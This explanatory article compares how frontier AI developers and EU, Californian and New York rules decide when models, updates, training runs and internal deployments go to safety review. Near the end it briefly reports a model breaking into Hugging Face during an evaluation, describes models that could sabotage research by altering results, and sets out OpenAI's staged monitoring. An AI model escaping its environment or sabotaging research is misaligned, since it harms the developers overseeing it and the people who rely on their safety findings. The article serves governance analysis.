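# Triggers for Internal Safety Review at Frontier AI Developers

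## What internal safety review is and what sends a decision to it

Internal safety review is the process in which an AI company examines one of its own models, or a decision about a model, for the risk of serious harm. It matters most at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have published policies on how they test for dangerous abilities, like carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone build a biological weapon, and what safeguards they add when they find such abilities. The few reviewers see only the cases that reach them through a rule, a test or a colleague.

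A review trigger is a condition that, when met, sends a project, model or decision to safety review. Screening is the quick first check of whether the condition is met. A missed case is a hazardous change that screening does not send to review, which increases risk. A false alarm is a harmless change that screening does send, which causes delay and takes up reviewers' time. When a team screens its own project, the screening is a self-assessment.

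### From training to release, and after

A developer trains a new model first on a very large body of text, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Staff begin using the model in their own work before the developer releases it to customers, and the developer keeps changing it after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

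Developers can review a training run before it starts, at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), or when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a looser arrangement in which staff track flags for misaligned behaviour during training, and these flags inform decisions on whether to continue or modify the run.

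Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company releases it. A model used this way may already write the company's code and have access to its systems. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list internal misuse, theft and harmful autonomous action among the dangers that can arise before release, and observe that outside checks on developers mostly do not cover this stage. So if the company's own reviewers do not examine a model in internal use, probably nobody else will.

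Release is the most obvious point for a review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, every frontier model meant for release first goes through a suite of tests. It is harder to decide which updates after release need review. A developer may train the model further, connect it to a new tool, let customers adapt it with their own data, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A dangerous ability can therefore come from a change that nobody at the company considers a new model.

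Other developers also commit to testing over the same period. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as examples of these commitments. The timing alone does not specify which models and changes the testing covers.

### Who screens, who reviews, who decides

At OpenAI, a team builds a model or update, and the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI safety leaders who review the evidence and advise the company's leadership. The SAG judges how capable the model is and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security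 Committee oversees this process and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The arrangement dates from the first version of the policy, in December 2023, which *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents. Escalation means passing a decision up such a chain to a person or body with more authority or expertise.

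The SAG has less power than its place in the review process might suggest. Leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which OpenAI states in the framework cannot "filibuster". The SAG does make the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but the framework doesn't assign anyone to make the initial judgment. Someone closer to the project has to notice that a case is unclear before the SAG can settle it, and that person may well be on the team that wants to launch.

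OpenAI's more recent account is similarly loose. A safety review now takes place between stages, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under that wording, a company can review every model it makes while showing only a fraction of them to its most senior reviewers.

Gomez and colleagues propose adding an internal audit function that reports to the board. Its auditors would examine the controls themselves, including release gates, escalation and the power to override. Auditors do not need to wait for a trigger. If they start from a list of everything the company launched, rather than from the SAG's files, they can find changes that nobody sent to the SAG. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing such broad assurance at frontier developers.

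### The trigger and the threshold

A review trigger starts a review. It is easily confused with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a review finds that a model has reached it.

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model at High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

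When a trigger applies to a model, staff run automated tests on it and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and may then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper research, such as having human experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. If a model is never sent to review, the SAG cannot find that it has crossed a threshold, even if the model has the dangerous ability.

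The share of hazardous changes a company catches depends heavily on screening, the first step. As a hypothetical example, suppose screening sends 60 percent of hazardous changes to review, and reviewers recognise 95 percent of the hazards they see. The company then catches 57 percent of its hazardous changes (0.60 × 0.95). Perfect tests would raise that only to 60 percent, while perfect screening would raise it to 95 percent without any change to the tests.

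The wording of OpenAI's framework helps explain why people confuse the trigger for review with the threshold. The framework covers deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address, so someone has to guess the test results before deciding whether to run the tests.

### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in how much judgement they require. A fixed trigger is one that two people with the same facts would apply in the same way, such as a date or a multiple of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). A discretionary trigger depends on someone's judgement and usually contains phrases like "substantial increase" or "plausible chance". In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) reports a fairly pure fixed trigger from OpenAI's research systems: every research job that involves agentic inference, in which a model takes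 actions to carry out tasks, must have a link to an approved safety case. Two engineers would seldom disagree about whether a job fits that description, though they might disagree for a long time about whether it represents a substantial increase in capability.

Triggers also differ in what sets them off. A calendar-based trigger recurs at a set interval. Anthropic, for example, periodically issues a Risk Report, which sets out the overall level of risk from its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, commits the company to determining every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. The date is fixed, but an update may not follow, since OpenAI will not consider one necessary if, among other things, the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Gomez and colleagues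 give roughly 110 days as the interval between major model releases, and at that pace at least one release falls between any two six-monthly checks.

An event-based trigger follows an incident or a warning test result. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one of each at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The warning was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in preparation, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its research environments. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Such events can trigger a review under a fixed rule (a score above a set level) or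 a discretionary one (an incident someone considers serious).

A person-based trigger starts when an employee raises a concern. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework or about how the company implements it. OpenAI's later document on legal compliance lists employee escalation among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback, and reports from regulators or the press.

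### One update under each kind of trigger

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. In January a developer releases a model after a full review, which finds it below the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. In March a product team fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on a small, specialised set of records of engineers debugging software. This takes one percent of the compute used to train the original. The team also gives the model a new tool for running commands on other computers. The updated model scores three points higher on the team's coding tests. Its launch is set for March 20, and nobody runs the cyberattack tests on it.

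Suppose the update is in fact hazardous. The model has become good at finding faults and can now act on other machines, so it can break into reasonably well-defended systems. It would cross the threshold if anyone tested it.

First, suppose a fixed trigger requires review when a model's training compute is at least four times that of the last model reviewed. The figure for the update is 1.01 times, so everyone who applies the rule will agree that no review is required, but their agreement doesn't make that answer right. The rule is based only on training compute, and half of this hazard came from a tool. A different fixed trigger, which requires review of every new tool for running commands, would send the update to the reviewers before launch, but it would also send them many harmless tools.

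When a trigger is discretionary, such as a "substantial increase" in capability, the result depends on who does the screening. A product manager might see a three-point gain on a coding test and a small training run, and answer no. A security specialist might consider what a model that can find software faults could do with a command line, and answer yes. If the screening is a self-assessment and the specialist works in another department, the update can go out unreviewed without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI's framework could be quoted in support of either answer. It says that fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly, but it also covers significant new features that make the old reports out of date.

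If the trigger is calendar-based, with a review of all models in use on January 1 and July 1, the update does reach the reviewers, but 103 days after launch. This assumes the July review covers the model as it then stands, including the tool. If staff work from a list of model names and the update kept the old name, they may reuse January's finding.

An event-based trigger tied to a test result, such as a score above 50 percent on the cyberattack tests, sends nothing to review here, because the team never ran those tests. Such a trigger works only if another trigger prompts the test first or the developer routinely tests everything. An event-based trigger tied to incidents needs no test. It might start a review in May, after a customer uses the model to get into a hospital's network and the hospital complains. The reviewers would then have good information, but the review would come too late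 to prevent the harm to the hospital.

The remaining trigger is person-based. An engineer on the product team sees the updated model break into a practice machine that the January version could not, and she tells the safety staff. If she tells them before March 20, and they have the authority to hold the launch while they investigate, the update gets reviewed in time, even though no compute rule, date or test score would have sent it to review. The company cannot count on such a report, because it depends on her being in the room, understanding what she sees, and being willing to hold up her own team's launch on a suspicion.

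## Written triggers for model releases and updates

Companies write triggers down so that review of a hazardous update does not depend on an engineer noticing the hazard. Almost any rule will send a new flagship model to review, but the rules differ on smaller changes, such as a fine-tuned version, a cheaper copy, or a new tool attached to an old model. Most rules require a comparison with an earlier model, so whether an update is reviewed depends heavily on which earlier model the screener picks.

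### OpenAI's "plausible chance" test

The central rule of the Preparedness Framework has two conditions. OpenAI applies the framework to a deployment, whether new or updated, if there is a "plausible chance" that it will reach a capability threshold and if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that go with that threshold. (A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and how well those protections work.)

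The condition about existing reports can exempt many cases from a new review. Suppose OpenAI has already treated one model as High in biology and written a Safeguards Report for it. A later model with similar biological ability and the same protections will almost certainly reach High too, but as written, the condition does not require a new review for that reason alone. The later model would need one if it might reach Critical, or if it might reach High in a field the old report did not cover.

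The rule also works only where a threshold exists. OpenAI has set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and put nuclear and radiological risks on a list for further research, without thresholds. If an update made a model much better at political manipulation, that improvement would not trigger the rule, because there is no threshold for it to reach.

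OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers, and some are much more open to interpretation than others. The broadest is every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. This comes close to a fixed trigger, because nobody has to estimate what the model can do. However, OpenAI does not define "frontier" and only gives two models of the time, o1 and o3, as examples. A small, cheap model released alongside a flagship may or may not count.

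OpenAI's framework covers agentic systems that represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", even if the company uses them only internally. To apply this test, the screener compares the new system with the best existing one. An agent that only matches the frontier does not count as an increase, though it may give many more people access to that level of capability.

Changes around an existing model can also count. OpenAI names three: letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. These are covered if they are significant and make the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". This is the only example that doesn't depend on the model itself becoming more capable, so it best fits the case where an existing model is given a new tool. But screeners can apply it only if they know what the existing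 reports assumed. For example, a product manager who has never read the reports can't tell whether adding a command-line tool makes them obsolete.

The remaining example covers incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) that show unexpectedly significant increases in capability. This trigger is nearly circular, because staff may not discover the increase without running the tests it is supposed to prompt. Ordinary product tests might reveal the increase if they measure the skills that improved.

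The relaxed rule for fine-tuned versions of models below the High threshold is in a footnote that also covers distilled models and quantized ones (stored with less precise numbers to reduce running costs). A significant increase in capability would end the exemption, but OpenAI does not specify the baseline for measuring that increase. For example, a product team might fine-tune a hypothetical model once a month, each time raising its success rate on a set of hard cyberattack tasks by a tenth of the previous value. If the rate starts at 15 percent, it reaches about 47 percent after twelve updates (0.15 × 1.1¹²). If the team compares each version with the previous one, it sees twelve small improvements and may send none of them to review, whereas a comparison with the last version the SAG examined would show that the rate had tripled.

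The exemption in the footnote applies only to descendants of models below High, so it covers fewer of the company's models as they improve, even if the text stays the same. A fine-tuned version of Astra, for example, does not qualify. It could still avoid review by the other route, if OpenAI considers that an existing Safeguards Report already addresses its risks.

The rule also hardly covers new ways of using a model that has already been released. In the same framework, OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get from it, because people keep finding better scaffolds, the programs that wrap a model and supply it with tools and intermediate steps. If someone outside OpenAI published a scaffold in May that doubled what a model released in January could do, OpenAI would have deployed nothing new, and none of the four examples would apply.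 The company does promise to watch for such advances and reassess its evaluations as needed, and staff can ask the SAG for a fast-track decision when a risk develops rapidly, but both measures depend on someone noticing the change.

The SAG's final say in ambiguous cases has the same weakness, because under the framework a team that considers its own case clear does not have to consult the SAG.

### A revision that has not appeared

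In April 2025, OpenAI said it would review its safety framework at least once a year and expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the early warnings about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress.

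In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cyberattacks under the existing Preparedness Framework, making it the first model to receive that label. Late that month, OpenAI was still working on a separate framework for its safety-case practices in training. No new version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by late November 2026, so the April 2025 wording remains the published rule on which releases and updates the SAG must see.

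OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to its next stage, so somewhat less depends on how people interpret the word "plausible". People would rarely disagree about whether a model has moved from internal to external deployment, because the move is observable. The requirement helps less with updates, because a model that customers already use has no later stage to enter. A change to such a model triggers a stage review only if OpenAI treats the changed model as a new one.

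### Anthropic's compute multiple and its clock

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models in full at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after every three months of improvements made after the main training.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up (3 × 3). By the same arithmetic, a model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor and methods twice as efficient reaches the fourfold trigger, although a measure of raw compute would show only a doubling.

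The adjustment makes the trigger less exact, because engineers can read the raw compute from a log but have to estimate the gain in efficiency. Suppose the compute rose 2.5 times. An engineer who puts the efficiency gain at 1.4 gets a result of 3.5, and the model needs no full assessment. If her colleague puts the gain at 1.8, the result is 4.5 and a full assessment is required. Still, the multiple limits their disagreement to a single quantity, which is considerably better than arguing about what "significant" means.

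The first policy paired the fourfold testing interval with a sixfold safety buffer. The likely reason is that if tests show a model would need at least six times its effective compute to reach a capability threshold, the developer can scale up fourfold before the next test and still have a margin of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). In October 2024 Anthropic kept the interval but dropped the buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. The policy therefore no longer included a numerical basis for choosing an interval of four rather than three or eight.

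The same revision lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended, and that the delay had let its teams improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. According to its changelog, the company lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. A calendar trigger takes up reviewers' time even when nothing has changed, and a short interval can make each review worse. However, a breach is easy to see because the deadline is a fixed date, which a trigger such as a "significant" increase lacks.

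Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the mature form of these triggers. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model, to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It was if either of two conditions held:

- On automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, its performance had risen by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
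- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect.

If neither condition held, the model needed no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. The rule gave the Officer no power to waive an assessment that the numerical conditions required.

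Anthropic's baseline accounts for gradual improvement, which OpenAI's footnote does not cover. In the example of the twelve monthly updates, Anthropic's staff would have compared each version with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so the comparison would have covered the accumulated gains. Even if the automated tests had missed those gains, Anthropic would still have had to do a comprehensive assessment after six months.

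Six months is a long time for a model that customers are already using, though. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute of its predecessor could be released in the first month and not get its comprehensive assessment until the sixth, unless the Officer stepped in. The tests used to calculate the multiple were also automated and limited to known risks, so an ability nobody had thought to test could grow a great deal without changing the multiple.

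### Risk Reports in place of the multiple

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its capability thresholds hard to apply. On February 10 the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already adopted a trigger that avoided this difficulty. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 regardless of whether the threshold applied. Comparing a new model with a single named one is much easier than judging whether a system could replace a junior researcher.

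Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, removing the fourfold multiple and the six-month fine-tuning trigger. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models. It also requires an additional analysis when the company releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic refined the additional analysis requirement in May and the coverage of the reports in July.

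Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic still publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly deployed on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, when Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A similar rule with a 30-day deadline applies to models used internally.

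Although Risk Reports are due every three to six months, a model can be in public use for longer than six months before one has to cover it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on June 30, with a coverage date of May 31, and the next on December 30. A model released on June 1 would be in public use for 212 days before a Risk Report had to cover it. If Anthropic withdrew the model before the December report's coverage date, no Risk Report would have to cover it as a current model. Under the policy, only the rule on significantly more capable models would require an earlier analysis.

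The baseline for that rule has also changed. In February it was the models in the most recent Risk Report. In the July text it includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, and an analysis in a system card (the technical document published with a new model) is enough. Suppose a June Risk Report covers model A, model B comes out in August with such an analysis, and model C follows in October, far ahead of A but only a little ahead of B. C would need an extra analysis under the February wording but not under the July wording.

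That is reasonable if the analysis of B was good. The baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes something, so a string of small, unexamined updates can't shift it. But Anthropic intends its system cards to be less thorough than its Risk Reports, and a system card can now set the baseline for measuring the next increase.

The larger change is that the triggers in version 3.4 require a publication, whereas the fourfold multiple required a comprehensive assessment, in which staff had to test whether the model was near a capability threshold. Anthropic still has to present test results for each model in a Risk Report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. But the policy no longer sets a number or date that product teams can use to determine whether a particular update must go through the full set of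 tests before launch.

The policy's discretion now lies in the words "we determine". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, and so can decide that a trigger has or has not been met. Under the 2025 rule on comprehensive assessments, the Officer could only add assessments to those the numerical thresholds required.

Version 3.4 has firmer triggers for escalation once a Risk Report exists. The chief executive and the Officer normally approve the report. If the argument for going ahead depends largely on the claim that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. The Trust is independent of Anthropic's investors and appoints part of the company's board. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for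 automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review at any time. These triggers don't help with an update that nobody thought significant, because the Trust will probably learn of it only later, in the next report or briefing.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and indicators at Microsoft

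In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind also aimed to evaluate its models at set intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced both figures with a commitment to evaluate the company's most powerful models "regularly".

The main trigger mechanism is the early-warning evaluation, a test with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level of capability, which Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level. The threshold must be low enough that a model scoring below it cannot pass the critical level before the next round of tests. How low that is depends on how often the tests run and how fast models improve. If a model gains five points between rounds and the critical level corresponds to a score of 60, an alert at 55 is just low enough.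 If the gain doubles to ten points, the same alert can come too late, because a model that scores 54 in one round triggers no alert and can score 64 in the next. If a developer says only that it tests "regularly", without giving an interval, outsiders cannot check whether its threshold is low enough.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to OpenAI's approach to updates. Google DeepMind makes a fuller risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Both conditions for later versions are discretionary, but they cover a new capability that leaves the average score unchanged, which a rule based on overall performance would miss.

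Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 instead bases its trigger on general ability. Staff run a quick check on the company's most advanced models, using benchmarks of abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that does well enough on these "leading indicators" gets a deeper assessment of its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The benchmarks are cheap to run, and staff don't have to guess beforehand whether a model is dangerous. But the check can miss narrow changes. For example, fine-tuning a middling model on virology papers may make it more dangerous in that field while its general reasoning scores stay flat or fall.

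### Release triggers in European, Californian and New York law

Some of these questions have had legal answers since 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both are fixed triggers, provided the developer's compute records are accurate.

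California's compute count includes later work on the same model. If the original training took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes another 0.3 × 10²⁶, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold and makes the model a frontier model. Many small updates can add up in the same way. But the count measures computation rather than capability, so adding a new tool or a better scaffold doesn't change it.

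Europe's detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory fully assesses systemic risk before placing a model on the European market and has three separate duties afterward.

One requirement is that signatories run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each signatory chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, the range of users with access, or the tools available to the model. A company could meet this requirement with either quite fixed or vague triggers.

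A signatory also has to update its Model Report, the document on the model's risks that it sends to the European Commission's AI Office, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting those risks. Examples include further training, new tools and serious incidents. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory has to finish the new assessment before making the changed model available.

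Finally, a signatory updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. One ground for skipping an update is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To use this exemption, the developer needs a reference model whose risks it understands well and has found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. This is one of the few written definitions of a harmless update. It requires the developer to show similarity, whereas OpenAI, in its footnote, presumes that a derived model is safe unless there is reason to believe otherwise.

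California's trigger for updates is much shorter. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify.

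New York's RAISE Act will add little on releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The better-known differences are in incident reporting, where developers have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company whose release rule works under California's law can probably use it in both states.

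### How OpenAI turned the laws into company rules

OpenAI responded to these laws with its Frontier Governance Framework. When it announced the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the new document as applying that framework's relevant parts to legal requirements. The company now uses two sets of triggers at once, and a model can meet one set without meeting the other.

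The older Preparedness Framework selects models by expected ability, while the newer governance framework uses legal definitions. OpenAI notes in the governance document that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A very large model with mediocre skills would fall under the governance framework because of its compute alone. A small model specialised in virology might stay below both legal thresholds and still have a plausible chance of reaching High in biology. This difference is useful because each framework can cover models that the other misses.

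The governance framework also sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while in the older document OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difference may be small in practice, because for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top two of the new framework's three risk tiers repeat the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. An update that looks harmless by the older measure will usually look harmless by the newer one.

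The new document's main addition is harmful manipulation as a category of risk, so a more persuasive update could in principle lead to a new assessment. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. Incidents would then trigger the review, so some manipulation would have to occur first.

For models subject to the European Act, OpenAI repeats the Code's standard that a Model Report needs updating when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after a risk assessment, but does not repeat the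 Code's requirement to finish the assessment and update before a deliberate change reaches the market.

The six-monthly check on the most capable models has three exceptions, each with a weakness. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, but it can invoke this exception without running tests to confirm that. It can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, and the plan alone is sufficient. If the check falls on July 1 and the new model is due on July 25 but slips to October, the old model stays in use with an old report, and the framework has no rule for what happens next. The last exception is the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test, which is the hardest of the three to apply too broadly, as long as the company runs the required benchmark comparison.

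OpenAI's commitment to lighter tests is weaker than the Code's. Signatories of the Code commit to running these tests at appropriate trigger points. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, and that the trigger points "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A product team cannot tell from this wording whether a particular update needs testing. The release of an updated model would make an excellent fixed trigger because it is easy to observe and requires no forecast. A few automated tests on each update would also supply the evidence that the "unexpectedly significant" rule in the Preparedness Framework lacks.

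OpenAI's document gives no separate criterion for when a model is "substantially modified" in California's sense. Readers have to infer one from the European rule on report updates and the passage on lighter tests.

Another provision in the framework could be more useful than all of these. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records a justification that includes the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification may cease to hold. In effect, the people who review a model can write triggers for reviewing it again. For example, a justification might state that the approval assumes no command-line access and no fine-tuning by customers. Anyone who later added either would know, without estimating any capability, that the approval no longer covered the product. How well this works depends on how specific the conditions are and whether product teams see them, and OpenAI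 specifies neither.

The governance framework gives no one a final say, like the SAG's, on whether a doubtful case is covered. It assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one for the United States and one in Ireland for the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions.

### The rules side by side

| Company or law | Trigger for a release or update | Type | Who decides in doubtful cases |
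|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Every frontier model planned for external deployment | Nearly fixed; "frontier" is undefined | SAG |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Other deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold not already addressed | Discretionary | SAG, if someone raises the case |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Case for accepting the risks materially undermined; check every six months | Discretionary; calendar-based with three exceptions | No body named for this purpose |
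| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 (replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | Mostly fixed | Responsible Scaling Officer, who could add assessments |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | Calendar-based | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Discretionary | Responsible Scaling Officer |
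| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | First external deployment; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Nearly fixed for new models; discretionary for updates | The company |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | High scores on benchmarks of general ability | Event-based (test result) | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market; trigger points for lighter tests; material changes; six-monthly updates | Mixed | The developer at first, under the AI Office's supervision |
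| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" model above 10²⁶ operations | Fixed for compute; discretionary for modifications | The developer, by criteria that large developers must publish |
| New York, RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Close to California's | As in California | The developer at first |

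## Written triggers for training runs and internal use

For years, safety policies tied review mainly to release, because companies worried mostly about dangers involving outsiders. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use. OpenAI followed this logic in its Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical capability threshold. Release is also a convenient time for a review, since the model is finished and someone has to approve a launch date.

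This approach leaves out harm that doesn't need an outside user. In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents involving models that had never been available to the public, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes further risks from the company's own staff. Researchers often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released versions, and a malicious employee could use one for a cyberattack or have a model help steal its own weights.

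A model could also sabotage the research it helps with, by altering a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, so a model would have many opportunities to do this. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company expects the risk from misaligned models to apply, in the near term, mostly to systems used extensively inside AI companies. Such systems could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. If the first review happens just before release, the reviewers may rely on tests that the model helped to write.

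### OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The incident began in an evaluation. Evaluations can easily fall outside both categories because staff are neither training the model nor using it for practical work, but the model may still spend hours running code.

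On August 18, OpenAI published a broader rule that requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High for cyberattacks. Most of this rule is close to a fixed trigger, because an engineer can see whether a job is an evaluation and whether the model has tools. Whether a model has reached "Sol capability" is less clear, since a small model could be worse than Sol at most things but better at hacking. OpenAI partly covers that case with another rule, which applies its strictest security safeguards, such as isolation from the internet, to all cyber-related work regardless of the model.

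The monitoring system screens in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

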